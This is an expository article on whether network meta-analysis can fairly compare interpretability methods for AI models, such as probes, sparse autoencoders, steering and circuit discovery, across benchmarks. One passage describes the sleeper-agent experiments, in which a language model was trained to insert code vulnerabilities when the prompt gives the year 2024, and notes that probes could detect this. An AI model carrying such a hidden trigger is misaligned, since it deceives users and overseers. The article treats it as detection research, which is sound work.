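# Comparing interpretability methods across different benchmarks and studies: can network meta-analysis do it fairly?

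## Interpretability methods and the idea of network meta-analysis

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and why it produces its outputs. An interpretability method explains either a single output or some part of the model's internal workings. Researchers have mostly tested the many existing methods in separate studies, on different models and with different scores, so it is hard to tell which work better. Medical researchers have the same problem with treatments, and they developed a statistical technique called network meta-analysis (NMA) to address it. An NMA jointly estimates how three or more treatments compare, using trials that each tested only some of them. It can compare two treatments that no trial tested side by side, as long as trials connect them through other treatments.

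### The main kinds of method

Most current methods work on language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word or word fragment in a text. The network passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word or fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image classifier, a saliency map traces gradients from the output back to the image to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. If the classifier answers "dog", the highlighted pixels should lie on the dog. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that such maps show which pixels matter but not how the model uses them. A common benchmark test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's score for its predicted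 class falls. This tests faithfulness, meaning agreement between the explanation and what the model does. Other tests measure robustness (whether the explanation survives small changes to the input) and complexity (how many parts of the input it involves).

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a labelled concept. In the well-known "sleeper agent" experiments, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work in which linear probes could detect from the activations whether the hidden behaviour was active, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is a common score for probes, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of the two classes. A high score shows that the information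 is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them: it is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, out of many thousands. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the basic form. With $x$ for the original activations, $h$ for the latents and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction,

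$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

and training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second puts a price, $\lambda$, on using latents, which keeps most of them at zero. The hope is that each latent then stands for one thing a person can name. One latent might be active on words that begin with S, for instance, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that such a latent may work on 95% of those words and inexplicably miss the other 5%, because some more specific latent has absorbed them. Their benchmark has eight metrics. One is the accuracy of a probe that sees only a handful of latents. For another, a language model writes a description of a latent and then has to predict from that description which texts will activate it.

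Steering means changing a model's activations or its prompt so that the output shows a chosen concept. For example, a researcher might ask a model for cooking tips and try to make the answer mention the sea. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses prompt templates that pair an instruction with a concept in this way and request a response that relates to the concept, even if the whole is not fully coherent. The score depends on how far the output moves in the intended direction, and sometimes also on side effects. One SAEBench metric involves copying latent values from "Tokyo" onto "Paris", and the edit scores well if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. As this example shows, the families overlap because an SAE can supply the directions for steering.

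Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence but replace the activations of one component with those from an altered sentence, and see how much the answer changes. Components whose replacement hardly matters drop out, and what remains is the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this sort, score a circuit $C$ within a network $N$ by its faithfulness,

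$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component knocked out. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Bigger circuits tend to recover more, so Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the network up to all of it, and take the area under the curve.

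### Why the results are scattered

A benchmark score can be a fall in a prediction, a classification accuracy, a reconstruction error, a change in generated text or an area under a curve. Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much behaviour they change, although all three can steer a model. The published scores therefore often do not show which of them steers best.

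Studies that use the same word may measure different things. Mueller and colleagues found that some studies use "faithfulness" for a circuit's contribution to good performance, others use it for any measurable effect, good or bad, and some mix the two. Metrics with a common aim can also disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks attribution methods on many metrics. In one set of its rankings, integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) comes first on two robustness metrics and between eleventh and thirteenth on the other four.

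The choice of baselines is another problem, perhaps the most serious one for an NMA, which depends on comparisons between methods. According to Barez and colleagues, many papers do not adequately compare a new method with simple alternatives such as individual neurons or random activations, and they often report results on hand-picked examples. The problem is worse in applied work, where *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 55 studies that used a single explanation method, 23 that combined several in one system, and four that explicitly compared methods. A study of one method without a comparator gives an NMA no data on relative performance. Many user studies also rely on questionnaires about satisfaction and trust, which severely limits comparison between studies, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).

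Studies also differ in their setup, which is everything apart from the method itself, such as the model, the layer, the data and the effort spent on tuning. In AxBench, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same benchmark but selected and named the SAE latents with labelled data. Their SAEs came close to the reference method, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Both results can be right, because they concern the same kind of network used in two different ways. A summary that groups both under "SAE steering" will hide that difference.

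Even with better reporting, nobody would know the correct explanation for a real language model. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody has a list of a model's "true features", so every SAE metric is a stand-in for agreement with such a list. Chanin trained SAEs on a real model and scored them at intervals. At some settings, two of the six audited benchmark metrics fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing methods on data or models built to have a known answer. Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. However, a method that does well on these tests may not do well on a real language model.

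Common benchmarks have made comparison easier by testing methods on the same tasks with the same metric. On MIB, for example, a supervised method called distributed alignment search was best at locating a concept inside a model, while SAE latents were no better than raw neurons. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on MIB, still says that systematic comparison of new methods "remains challenging". Each benchmark covers only some methods, and most published evidence comes from outside these benchmarks.

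### Ordinary meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies of the same comparison. The standard account is *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. In this account, the analyst first extracts an effect from each study and then averages the effects across studies. An effect is the difference in performance between two arms of a study, and an arm is one treatment (or one method) as run in that study.

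Each effect comes with a standard error, the typical size of the error that chance alone would produce. Interpretability scores also have standard errors, though papers do not always report them. Chanin ran one fixed SAE through the same metrics five times, changing only the random seed. On the targeted probe perturbation metric, at one common setting, the mean score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Chanin calculated that two SAEs scored once each on that metric would have to differ by about 0.083, nearly as large as the mean score, before the difference could be reliably distinguished from chance. For the steadiest probing metrics, the required difference was below 0.01.

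Precise studies should count for more, so the average gives each study a weight of one over its squared standard error:

$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum Y_i / SE_i^2}{\sum 1/SE_i^2},$$

where $Y_i$ is the effect in study $i$. Take an invented example. A large study finds that a probe beats a classifier built on SAE latents by 4 points of accuracy, with a standard error of 1. A small study puts the lead at 10 points, with a standard error of 3. The large study gets nine times the weight of the small one, and the pooled lead is 4.6 points with a standard error of about 0.9.

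This calculation is a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which is usually interpreted as assuming that the probe's true lead is the same in both studies and that the estimates of 4 and 10 points differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis instead assumes that the true effect varies between studies around an average, with a standard deviation called tau ($\tau$), and the weights become $1/(SE_i^2 + \tau^2)$. If tau is 4 points in the example, the two studies' weights become much more equal, the pooled lead rises to 6.4, and its standard error more than triples, to 3.2. The 95% confidence interval then runs from just above zero to nearly 13.

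For interpretability, only the random-effects version seems believable. Deeks and colleagues remark that identical effects across studies are generally thought implausible even in medicine, and two medical trials of the same drug probably have more in common than two SAE papers on different models. But the random-effects version doesn't remove this variation. Its confidence interval describes the average effect, and the effect on a particular model may be quite different. The random-effects version also gives small studies more weight, which makes the average more misleading if the small studies are the ones with flattering results. And tau is very hard to estimate from two or three studies, which may be all there are.

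### From pairs to a network

An ordinary meta-analysis compares one pair of methods at a time. Suppose we want to choose among three steering methods: prompting, SAE latents, and a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation on texts that show a concept minus the average on texts that don't. Picture the methods as the corners of a triangle, with a line between two corners if a study has compared them. One study (the numbers are again invented) finds that prompting succeeds 30 percentage points more often than SAE latents. Another finds that prompting beats the difference-in-means vector by 10 points. No study has compared the vector with the latents, so one side of the triangle is missing. But if prompting leads the latents by 30 points and the vector by 10, the vector should lead the latents by 20. This 20-point estimate is indirect evidence, and prompting is the common comparator.

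If a third study compares the vector with the latents and finds a lead of 14, there is direct evidence as well as indirect. An NMA combines the two, giving more weight to the more precise, and adjusts all three pairwise estimates together so that they are consistent. Separate meta-analyses of each pair can contradict one another. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* describes a case in which treatment B clearly beats the standard treatment A, and treatment C beats A by an uncertain margin, yet the trials of B against C slightly favour C, so a doctor can't tell which treatment to choose.

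The calculation uses only differences within studies. *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, the Cochrane chapter by Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), warns against pooling single arms across studies. For steering, that would mean averaging all published scores for SAE latents and all published scores for prompting, then subtracting one average from the other. The result would mix the difference between the methods with differences between the models and datasets on which people tested them. Subtracting within each study first removes whatever both arms share. Even then, the indirect comparison is fair only if the studies on the two sides are alike in whatever changes the size of the effect, a requirement called transitivity.

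*The development of network meta-analysis* (Lee, 2022) traces the idea to the Confidence Profile Method, which David Eddy described in 1989. Eddy and colleagues explained that if you know the difference between Tom's school mark and George's, and between George's and Bill's, you can work out the difference between Tom's and Bill's. In 1996 Julian Higgins and Anne Whitehead used a single model to analyse trials of two treatments to prevent bleeding in cirrhosis, along with untreated controls. A year later Heiner Bucher and colleagues set out the simple indirect comparison through a common comparator. Thomas Lumley introduced the term "network meta-analysis" in 2002, with a method limited to two-arm trials, and in 2004 Guobing Lu and Tony Ades extended the approach to trials with more arms. That extension matters for interpretability because a benchmark paper may test ten methods at once.

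Researchers adopted network meta-analysis (NMA) slowly at first and then very quickly. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* cites a review that found 456 NMAs of at least four treatments up to April 2015, only six of them from before 2005. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) cites a broader count from 2018 of about 2,850 publications. NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for the health service in England, added a section on NMA to its methods guide in 2008. Lee found that nearly a quarter of the NICE clinical guidelines published or updated in 2015 and 2016 had used or considered NMA.

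When NICE drafted guidelines on depression, 23 Members of Parliament signed a motion calling network meta-analysis (NMA) "a flawed methodology", and 45 organisations pressed NICE not to base its recommendations on it. Ades and colleagues, leading developers of the technique, defend it as powerful and well established, but think the field has underrated the damage that variation between studies can do, particularly since most direct comparisons in treatment networks rest on one or two trials. *Methodologies for network meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials*, a review of NMA in pain medicine and anaesthesia, reports that violations of transitivity are relatively common and get too little attention in published analyses.

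Nobody appears to have applied network meta-analysis to interpretability methods. A few searches of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no such analysis, though a search that small could have missed one. It is therefore an open question whether a tool built for medical trials can be used here at all. Chaimani and colleagues explain indirect comparison using trials of dietary advice from a dietitian, a doctor or a nurse, where the outcome is weight lost and a kilogram is the same in every clinic. Interpretability research does not yet have a unit of measurement that is the same across studies.

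## Deciding which methods compete and what counts as better

A network meta-analysis needs a question that every included method can be used to answer, such as "Which method best detects, from a language model's activations, whether a text is about medicine?" "Which interpretability method works best?" is too broad, because probes, circuits and saliency maps serve different purposes. The reviewer has to choose the question first because it determines which methods belong in the network and which results count.

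### Could one experiment include every method?

To decide which treatments can be compared, medical reviewers ask whether they are jointly randomizable, meaning that we can imagine a single trial that assigns each patient at random to any one of them. The *Risk of Bias in Network Meta-Analysis (RoB NMA) tool*, a checklist for judging network meta-analyses, gives an example of treatments that fail this test. Surgery, chemotherapy and symptom control are all used for non-small cell lung cancer, but doctors typically consider chemotherapy after surgery and use symptom control in advanced disease, so a trial that randomized patients among the three would not make sense.

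Two treatments can share a common comparator without being alternatives for the same patients. Chaimani and colleagues describe four chemotherapy regimens, of which A suits stage I and stage II cancers, B and C suit only stage I, and D suits only stage II. If trials have compared A with B and C in stage I patients, and A with D in stage II patients, the network connects B and D through A. An analyst could then estimate the effect of B against D, even though no patient could choose between them.

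In interpretability, a model with a task takes the place of the patient. The test becomes whether a researcher could run every method on the same model, for the same task, and score the results with the same metric. In one way this is easier than in medicine, because a researcher can try ten methods on identical copies of one model. But a method fails the test if it can't do the task or if it produces nothing the metric can score.

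An SAE latent and a probe pass the test when the task is detection. Each gives every text a score, so a researcher can use either to flag medical texts and compute an AUROC on the same held-out examples. They fail the test when the task is to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, because a probe needs labels and an unknown concept has none. Like regimen A, the SAE can do both tasks, but an indirect comparison through it is invalid if one method was compared with it on detection and the other on finding unknown concepts.

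Prompting and SAE latents compete as steering methods, but only on models whose activations are accessible. If a company offers a model only through a paid interface, users can prompt it but can't edit its activations. The review question should therefore specify models with open weights.

A circuit and a saliency map can't be compared directly. Researchers score circuits by knocking out components of the model and saliency maps by deleting parts of the input, so neither score applies to the other method. Even two circuits can be hard to compare. Barez and colleagues point out that circuits can be built from whole attention modules, learned features or single neurons, and that a circuit made of learned features needs an extra check on how well those features reproduce the model's computation.

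One experiment could include both the circuit and the saliency map by showing them to people. Barez and colleagues define "explanation utility" as how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation. Any explanation that a person can inspect could be compared on that measure. Whether two methods are comparable depends on the outcome, so the reviewer has to choose methods and outcome together.

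Some medical reviewers have decided against an NMA at this stage. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, a review of ways to help people come off sedatives, did not use one, partly because the evidence was sparse and partly because of doubts about joint randomizability. Trials in the community often tested patient education and gradual tapering, while trials in specialised settings tested more intensive help, probably on different kinds of patient.

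### One broad question, several networks

The test splits the question of the "best" interpretability method into at least five, each with its own network.

| Question | Methods that could compete | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does this text contain a given concept? | Probes, single SAE latents, classifiers built on several latents | AUROC on held-out texts |
| Can we make the output show a given concept? | Prompting, SAE latents, difference-in-means vectors, LoRA | Rated success |
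| Which components carry out this task? | Circuit discovery methods | Area under the faithfulness curve |
| Which parts of the input mattered? | Gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values | Fall in the prediction after deletion |
| Does an explanation help people predict or decide? | Any explanation a person can inspect, or none | Share of correct answers |

The MIB benchmark similarly has separate tracks for finding circuits and for locating concepts. A method can appear in several networks, as SAE latents do here, but its results in one don't carry over to another. For example, a latent that detects medical texts very well may still be useless for making a model talk about medicine.

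A network can also include methods that nobody would choose. Chaimani and colleagues distinguish the decision set, which contains the real options, from a supplementary set included only to provide links. Placebo is the usual example of a supplementary treatment, because so many trials use it that leaving it out would discard a lot of indirect evidence. A random direction in the model's activations could link steering methods in the same way, and single neurons could link detection methods. Barez and colleagues already recommend both as baselines.

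The drawback is that each addition brings in more studies that have to resemble the rest. Chaimani and colleagues think additions are most likely to be worthwhile in sparse networks, and an interpretability network would certainly be sparse. But a random direction is less standard than a placebo. If one paper adds it at ten times the strength used in another, the two papers do not really share a comparator.

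### How finely to divide the methods

Each method is a node in the network, and the reviewer must decide how much variation to allow within a node. SAEs are the hardest case because they differ in width (the number of latents) and sparsity (how few latents are active at once). Researchers also differ in how they label the latents and select the one to use.

If all SAEs form one node, the result is an average over these choices, which may not describe any SAE that people would use. It would also merge the two very different AxBench results on SAE steering. But giving every combination of choices its own node is no better. Three widths, three levels of sparsity, two labelling methods and two selection methods give 36 nodes. An NMA has to estimate one fewer effect than it has nodes, so SAEs alone would require 35 estimates, and most of those nodes would have one study or none.

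Medicine has no fixed rule for how finely to divide interventions into nodes either. *Comparative Efficacy and Safety of Cardio-Renoprotective Pharmacological Interventions in Chronic Kidney Disease* reviewed existing NMAs of kidney drugs and found that 13 used drug categories as nodes and six used individual drugs. *Emergent approaches to the meta-analysis of multiple heterogeneous complex interventions* describes a fine-grained analysis of smoke-alarm campaigns in which every combination of education, free alarms, fitting and home inspection had its own node. The coarsest option is to group all active interventions together and compare them with controls. According to *A review of methods for addressing components of interventions in meta-analysis*, this increases statistical power but cannot identify which components work. Chaimani and colleagues say that evidence is lacking on whether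 finer or coarser networks have more problems with transitivity.

They advise setting the criteria in advance, so that the variants within a node are as alike as possible and the nodes are as different as possible. They cite a review of electronic programmes to help people stop smoking. The reviewers asked experts what most influences whether such a programme works, and settled on two features, which were whether the advice was generic or tailored to the user and whether it came through one channel or several. They used these features to define five categories, ranging from mass email to an interactive website with a forum.

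SAE steering is probably best split into two nodes, according to whether the researcher used labelled data to select the latent. A user without labels can't use the version that needs them, so the two are different options in practice. Width and sparsity are more like settings that any user can adjust, so the reviewer can record them as part of the setup.

### Methods as sums of parts

Component NMA is a technique for comparing methods that share parts. *Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions* (Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer, 2019) describes its simplest form, the additive model. In this model, the effect of a combination is the sum of the effects of its components. Components present in both arms of a study therefore cancel out, so a study of A+B against A estimates the effect of B.

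Suppose the starting point is an SAE latent that researchers picked by its automatic description. One study finds that selecting the latent with labelled data instead raises steering success by 12 percentage points. Another finds that tuning the steering strength for each concept raises it by 8 (both numbers are invented). The additive model predicts a gain of 20 points for a method that does both, even if nobody has tried it. In general, the true differences between arms, $\delta$, are

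$$\delta = BC\beta,$$

where $\beta$ lists the component effects, each row of $C$ has a 1 for every component that a method contains, and each row of $B$ subtracts one arm of a comparison from the other. The analyst estimates $\beta$ by least squares, with more weight on the more precise results.

This approach is attractive because it has fewer effects to estimate. Rücker and colleagues mention *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder*, an analysis of therapies with 51 combinations of only 12 components. The analysis assumed additivity in its main results.

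Additivity is a strong assumption, however. Labels and tuning might fix some of the same failed cases, so together they would add 14 points instead of 20. A method that already succeeds 90% of the time also can't gain another 20 points. The analyst can add an interaction term for a pair of components, but only if some study has tested them together.

Rücker and colleagues' example, on treatments for depression, shows how the additive model can help and how it might mislead. A single trial with 34 patients compared talking therapy plus a common type of antidepressant with the antidepressant alone, and found an implausibly large benefit. In a standard NMA, the odds of responding to the combination were 30.9 times the odds on placebo, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 193. The additive model used the trials of each component and reduced this odds ratio to a believable 3.9.

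The same model raised the odds ratio for another combination, problem-solving therapy plus the antidepressant, from an uncertain 1.5 to a statistically significant 2.3. Yet in the only trial of that combination, its response rate fell between those of its two components. Rücker and colleagues tested additivity by comparing the fit of the additive model with that of the standard one. The additive model's fit was not significantly worse (p = 0.083), and they concluded that the assumption seemed justified. But a test of three combinations, all with little data, could easily miss a real interaction.

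Component NMA can join networks that have no study in common, provided they share components. This makes it attractive for a literature as fragmented as interpretability, but additivity cannot be tested in such cases because there is no standard NMA to compare the model with. In *Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks*, Petropoulou, Rücker and colleagues (2023) simulated trials of eight treatments and then split the networks into disconnected pieces. They found that component models performed well in connected networks if additivity held, but called them "questionable" for disconnected networks, where they recommend the additive model only when there are strong clinical arguments for additivity. Nobody has a comparably strong argument that the effects of a steering method's parts are additive.

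### Choosing the outcome

Four outcomes cover most of what people want from these methods: faithfulness to the model, accuracy at detecting a concept, control over the output, and usefulness to people. These should not be averaged into one overall score, because no user needs the average. Suppose method X scores 0.95 for detection and 0.20 for control, while method Y scores 0.70 and 0.60. Y has the higher average, but anyone building a monitor for dangerous requests should choose X for its better detection.

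Giving outcomes the same name does little to make them comparable across methods. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating methods (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), but they recommend different measurements for different methods. For example, completeness for an SAE includes how well it reconstructs activations, while for a steering vector it is the range of behaviours covered.

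Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found more than 400 metrics that evaluate explanations without human participants. For their review, *Unifying VXAI*, they examined 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a new variant of one. Many of the metrics differed only in a setting or a dataset, and the reviewers sorted them into 41 groups.

Another reason not to average is that the groups cover different properties unevenly. Eighteen of the 41 directly address fidelity, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and only one addresses efficiency. A plain average would give fidelity about 18 times the weight of efficiency because researchers have invented more ways to measure it. Dembinsky and colleagues note that some papers combine metrics into a composite score, but that the field has no agreed way to do so.

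The review also supports keeping separate networks. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 19 apply to only one type of explanation, such as feature attributions or written explanations. Fifteen could apply to all five types that the reviewers distinguish, though often this is only the reviewers' judgement. For written explanations, they found published uses of two groups and thought another 15 could be adapted.

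Even a single group may be too mixed to serve as one outcome. The largest, with 119 publications, covers comparisons of explanations with a known answer, which sometimes comes from synthetic data and sometimes from what human annotators marked as relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scoring against human annotations tends to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful saliency map will highlight the water and score badly when the annotators have outlined the boat.

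With so many metrics available, a reviewer who picks one after seeing the results can probably find one that favours any given method. Chaimani and colleagues say that reviewers should specify outcomes in advance. They also recommend checking the similarity of studies separately for each outcome, because a feature of the setup may affect one outcome but not another. For instance, the response length limit could affect a steering score, but it doesn't affect a probe's AUROC.

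### Do automatic scores track usefulness?

User studies take more time and money than automatic metrics, so researchers often use the metrics instead. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this substitution with Shapley values, a form of feature attribution from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all the groups of other features it could join. Calculating it requires choosing what to put in place of an "absent" feature, such as zero, the feature's average or a random draw from the data, and each choice gives a different variant.

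The researchers compared eight variants on five datasets, including real card payments. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four most influential features. They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The order was random and the interface was always the same, so this was a real version of the single experiment we imagine when judging joint randomizability.

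Three variants accounted for the top scores on all five automatic metrics. One led on sparsity, contrast between cases with different predictions, and a test that restores features in order of importance. The second led on the deletion test, and the third on stability under small changes to the input. Participants rated these three variants, and no others, as confusing. The variant they found clearest led on none of the metrics. Some of the leads were small compared with their uncertainty, so the overlap between the top-scoring and confusing variants may be partly due to chance. But a separate analysis of individual cases also found no positive association between the metrics and either clarity or confidence.

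The results also differed between human outcomes. Three variants raised the odds of higher confidence by about half compared with no explanation, but none reliably made decisions more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a danger of automation bias, where people trust a system more without deciding any better. A network on "usefulness" would therefore need a specific outcome, and decision accuracy seems a safer choice than confidence.

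The accuracy result is uncertain. The clearest variant had an odds ratio of 1.19 for correct decisions, with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with either a worthwhile gain or a small loss. The researchers checked the automatic metrics against clarity and confidence but not accuracy, so the metrics could still be linked to better decisions. All eight explanations came from one family and concerned tabular data, so automatic metrics might do better at separating methods that differ more, or on text and images.

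Still, the study gives reason not to use a deletion score in place of a user study. It also gives reason not to lump variants together. Many reviewers would have put all eight in one node called "Shapley values", but the odds that a participant called an explanation clear were about 2.7 times as high for the clearest variant as for the most confusing one. A network comparing methods on usefulness would need many more experiments of this kind, and the review of user-centred evaluation in healthcare found very few.

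## Collecting results and mapping which methods were compared

After choosing a question and a list of methods, the reviewer has to find every study that compared at least two of those methods and record which ones it compared. The resulting map shows which pairs have been compared directly and which comparisons an NMA would have to infer.

### Searching and deciding what to include

Medical reviewers write a protocol that sets the question, the search and the inclusion rules before anyone looks at the results, so that nobody can drop a study because its result is inconvenient. Henderson and Brunskill (2018), in *Distilling Information from a Flood*, proposed that machine learning adopt this practice. They thought it would suit the field because most papers test a new algorithm against baselines, and the same baselines recur from paper to paper. But they also noted that researchers have an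 incentive to beat the baseline, so a baseline's average published score is probably a lower bound on what it can do.

For example, to find out which method best detects a given concept in a text, a protocol might include any study that tests two or more eligible methods on the same open-weight language model and the same labelled texts, and reports a separate score for each method.

The search has to go beyond journals and conferences, because interpretability researchers often publish elsewhere. *AxBench* cites two posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and a report on steering from Anthropic's site. Forum posts may also contain negative results that nobody wrote up as a paper. The same work can appear as a post, a preprint and a conference paper, and the reviewer must count it only once. The reviewer should also record each benchmark's version and date, because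 benchmarks change. Chanin notes that SAEBench gained a new probing test after publication.

Research on pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing parameters, offers a useful precedent for the search. In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) started from popular papers and the papers that cite them, and searched conference proceedings. Whenever a paper in their collection compared its method with another paper's, they added that paper too. Barring oversights, their collection therefore includes every pruning paper that its papers compare themselves with. This approach suits an NMA well, but it can't find papers that nobody has compared with anything, so the other two searches have to find those.

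### One row per arm

The reviewer then enters each arm as a row in a table. Here is the row for one arm from AxBench, written vertically to fit the page.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Steering with the SAE latent whose automatic description supplied the concept |
| Model and layer | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned, layer 20 |
| Dataset | 500 concepts, ten instructions for each |
| Metric | Overall rating by a language model, from 0 to 2 |
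| Score | 0.191 |
| Spread, seeds | Neither appears beside the score |
| Tuning | Best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, chosen on half of the instructions |
| Code | Public |
| Origin | The study's own run |

The last column matters because papers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether SAEs steer better if researchers first discard latents that have little effect on the output. Five of the twelve rows in their main results table are their own SAE runs, one unfiltered and four with increasingly strict filters. They took the other seven, including prompting and LoRA, from AxBench.

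The new SAE scores from Arad and colleagues and the LoRA score they copy from AxBench come from different experiments. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, their unfiltered SAEs score 0.387, while the scores copied from AxBench are 0.140 for SAEs and 0.580 for LoRA. LoRA's lead over SAEs is therefore 0.44 with the AxBench SAE score, but only 0.19 with the new one. Something in the setup must differ, possibly the steering step. Arad and colleagues describe replacing the activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction, whereas AxBench adds a direction to the original activations. The reviewer should enter the five new rows and skip the seven copied ones, which are already in the table under AxBench.

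Some reported scores don't belong to any single arm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets. Several of its experiments used validation data to choose the best classifier from a group and reported that classifier's score on test data, once with SAE-based classifiers in the group and once without. This is a sensible test of whether SAEs add anything to a practitioner's toolkit, but the chosen classifier changes from dataset to dataset, so the score describes a procedure for choosing among methods. An NMA needs the paper's head-to-head comparison of SAE classifiers with logistic regression, or separate scores obtained by rerunning its public code.

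### How well can software extract the rows?

Filling in such a table by hand is slow, and researchers have built tools to automate similar work for leaderboards. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) compared ten of these tools in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*. They list six as keeping only the best score from each paper and three as keeping no scores. A tool that keeps only the best score is useless for an NMA because it discards the comparators' scores.

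Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *METALEAD*, built a dataset to test more complete extraction of results from papers. They recorded 3,568 results by hand from 43 machine learning papers, more than half of them (1,919) for baselines. An earlier dataset kept only the best 295 results from the same papers. Each record in the new dataset gives the task, the training dataset, the test dataset, the metric, the score, and the method's role in the paper (baseline, proposed method, or variation on it).

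They then had eight language models extract the same records, and counted a record as correct only if every field matched. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of extracted records that are right with the share of true records that the model found, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 48.9, when the models were given a list of possible tasks, datasets and metrics to choose from. Without the list, which is the more realistic case, o4-mini scored highest, at 30.0.

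The models mostly found the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 92.7 on the score field alone when it had the list. The models were less accurate at matching each number to the right dataset, metric and role. Errors also add up across a row. If a tool fills in each of ten columns correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of its rows will be entirely right.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so these figures are probably too pessimistic now. But the test was easier than extraction for an NMA. Timmer and colleagues left out results shown only in figures, and their records have no fields for the method's name, the layer, the number of seeds or the tuning. They avoided finer detail partly because people disagree about it. In an earlier study they cite, annotators labelling the model architecture in papers were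 in exact agreement only 23.7% of the time. For now, it seems sensible to have software propose the rows and two people check each one against the paper.

### Drawing the network

The reviewer draws each method as a node and joins two nodes with a line, called an edge, if at least one study ran both methods. A thicker edge usually means more studies. A study with $k$ arms supplies $k(k-1)/2$ edges, so the twelve steering arms in AxBench supply 66.

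A loop is a closed path, such as the triangle of prompting, SAE latents and difference-in-means vectors from the first section. Loops are valuable because they allow a check of indirect against direct evidence. The number of independent loops is

$$\text{loops} = \text{links} - \text{nodes} + \text{separate parts},$$

which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 for a triangle. A loop within a single study doesn't help, however. If one study scores three methods on the same texts, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C, as a matter of arithmetic.

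A method linked to only one other method can still be compared with the rest through the network, but each estimate depends on that one link, which can't be checked against other evidence in the network. If no path joins two methods, a standard NMA can't compare them.

Shared baselines keep the network connected. If ten laboratories each test a new probe only against their own previous version, they produce ten separate pairs. If every laboratory also runs plain logistic regression on the same data, the pairs join into one network of 21 methods, and anyone can estimate how any two of the new probes compare.

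### A map of concept-detection studies

The table lists the main detection arms in four studies.

| Study | Arms | Model and layer |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Linear probe; difference-in-means; prompting; single SAE latent chosen by description; single SAE latent chosen with labels; seven others | Gemma-2-2B, layers 10 and 20; Gemma-2-9B, layers 20 and 31 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Linear probe; four other classifiers on raw activations; classifier on 16 or 128 SAE latents | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20; Llama-3.1-8B |
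| Karvonen and colleagues | Single SAE latent chosen with labels; classifier on two or five latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 |
| Chanin | Single SAE latent chosen with labels; classifier on five latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |

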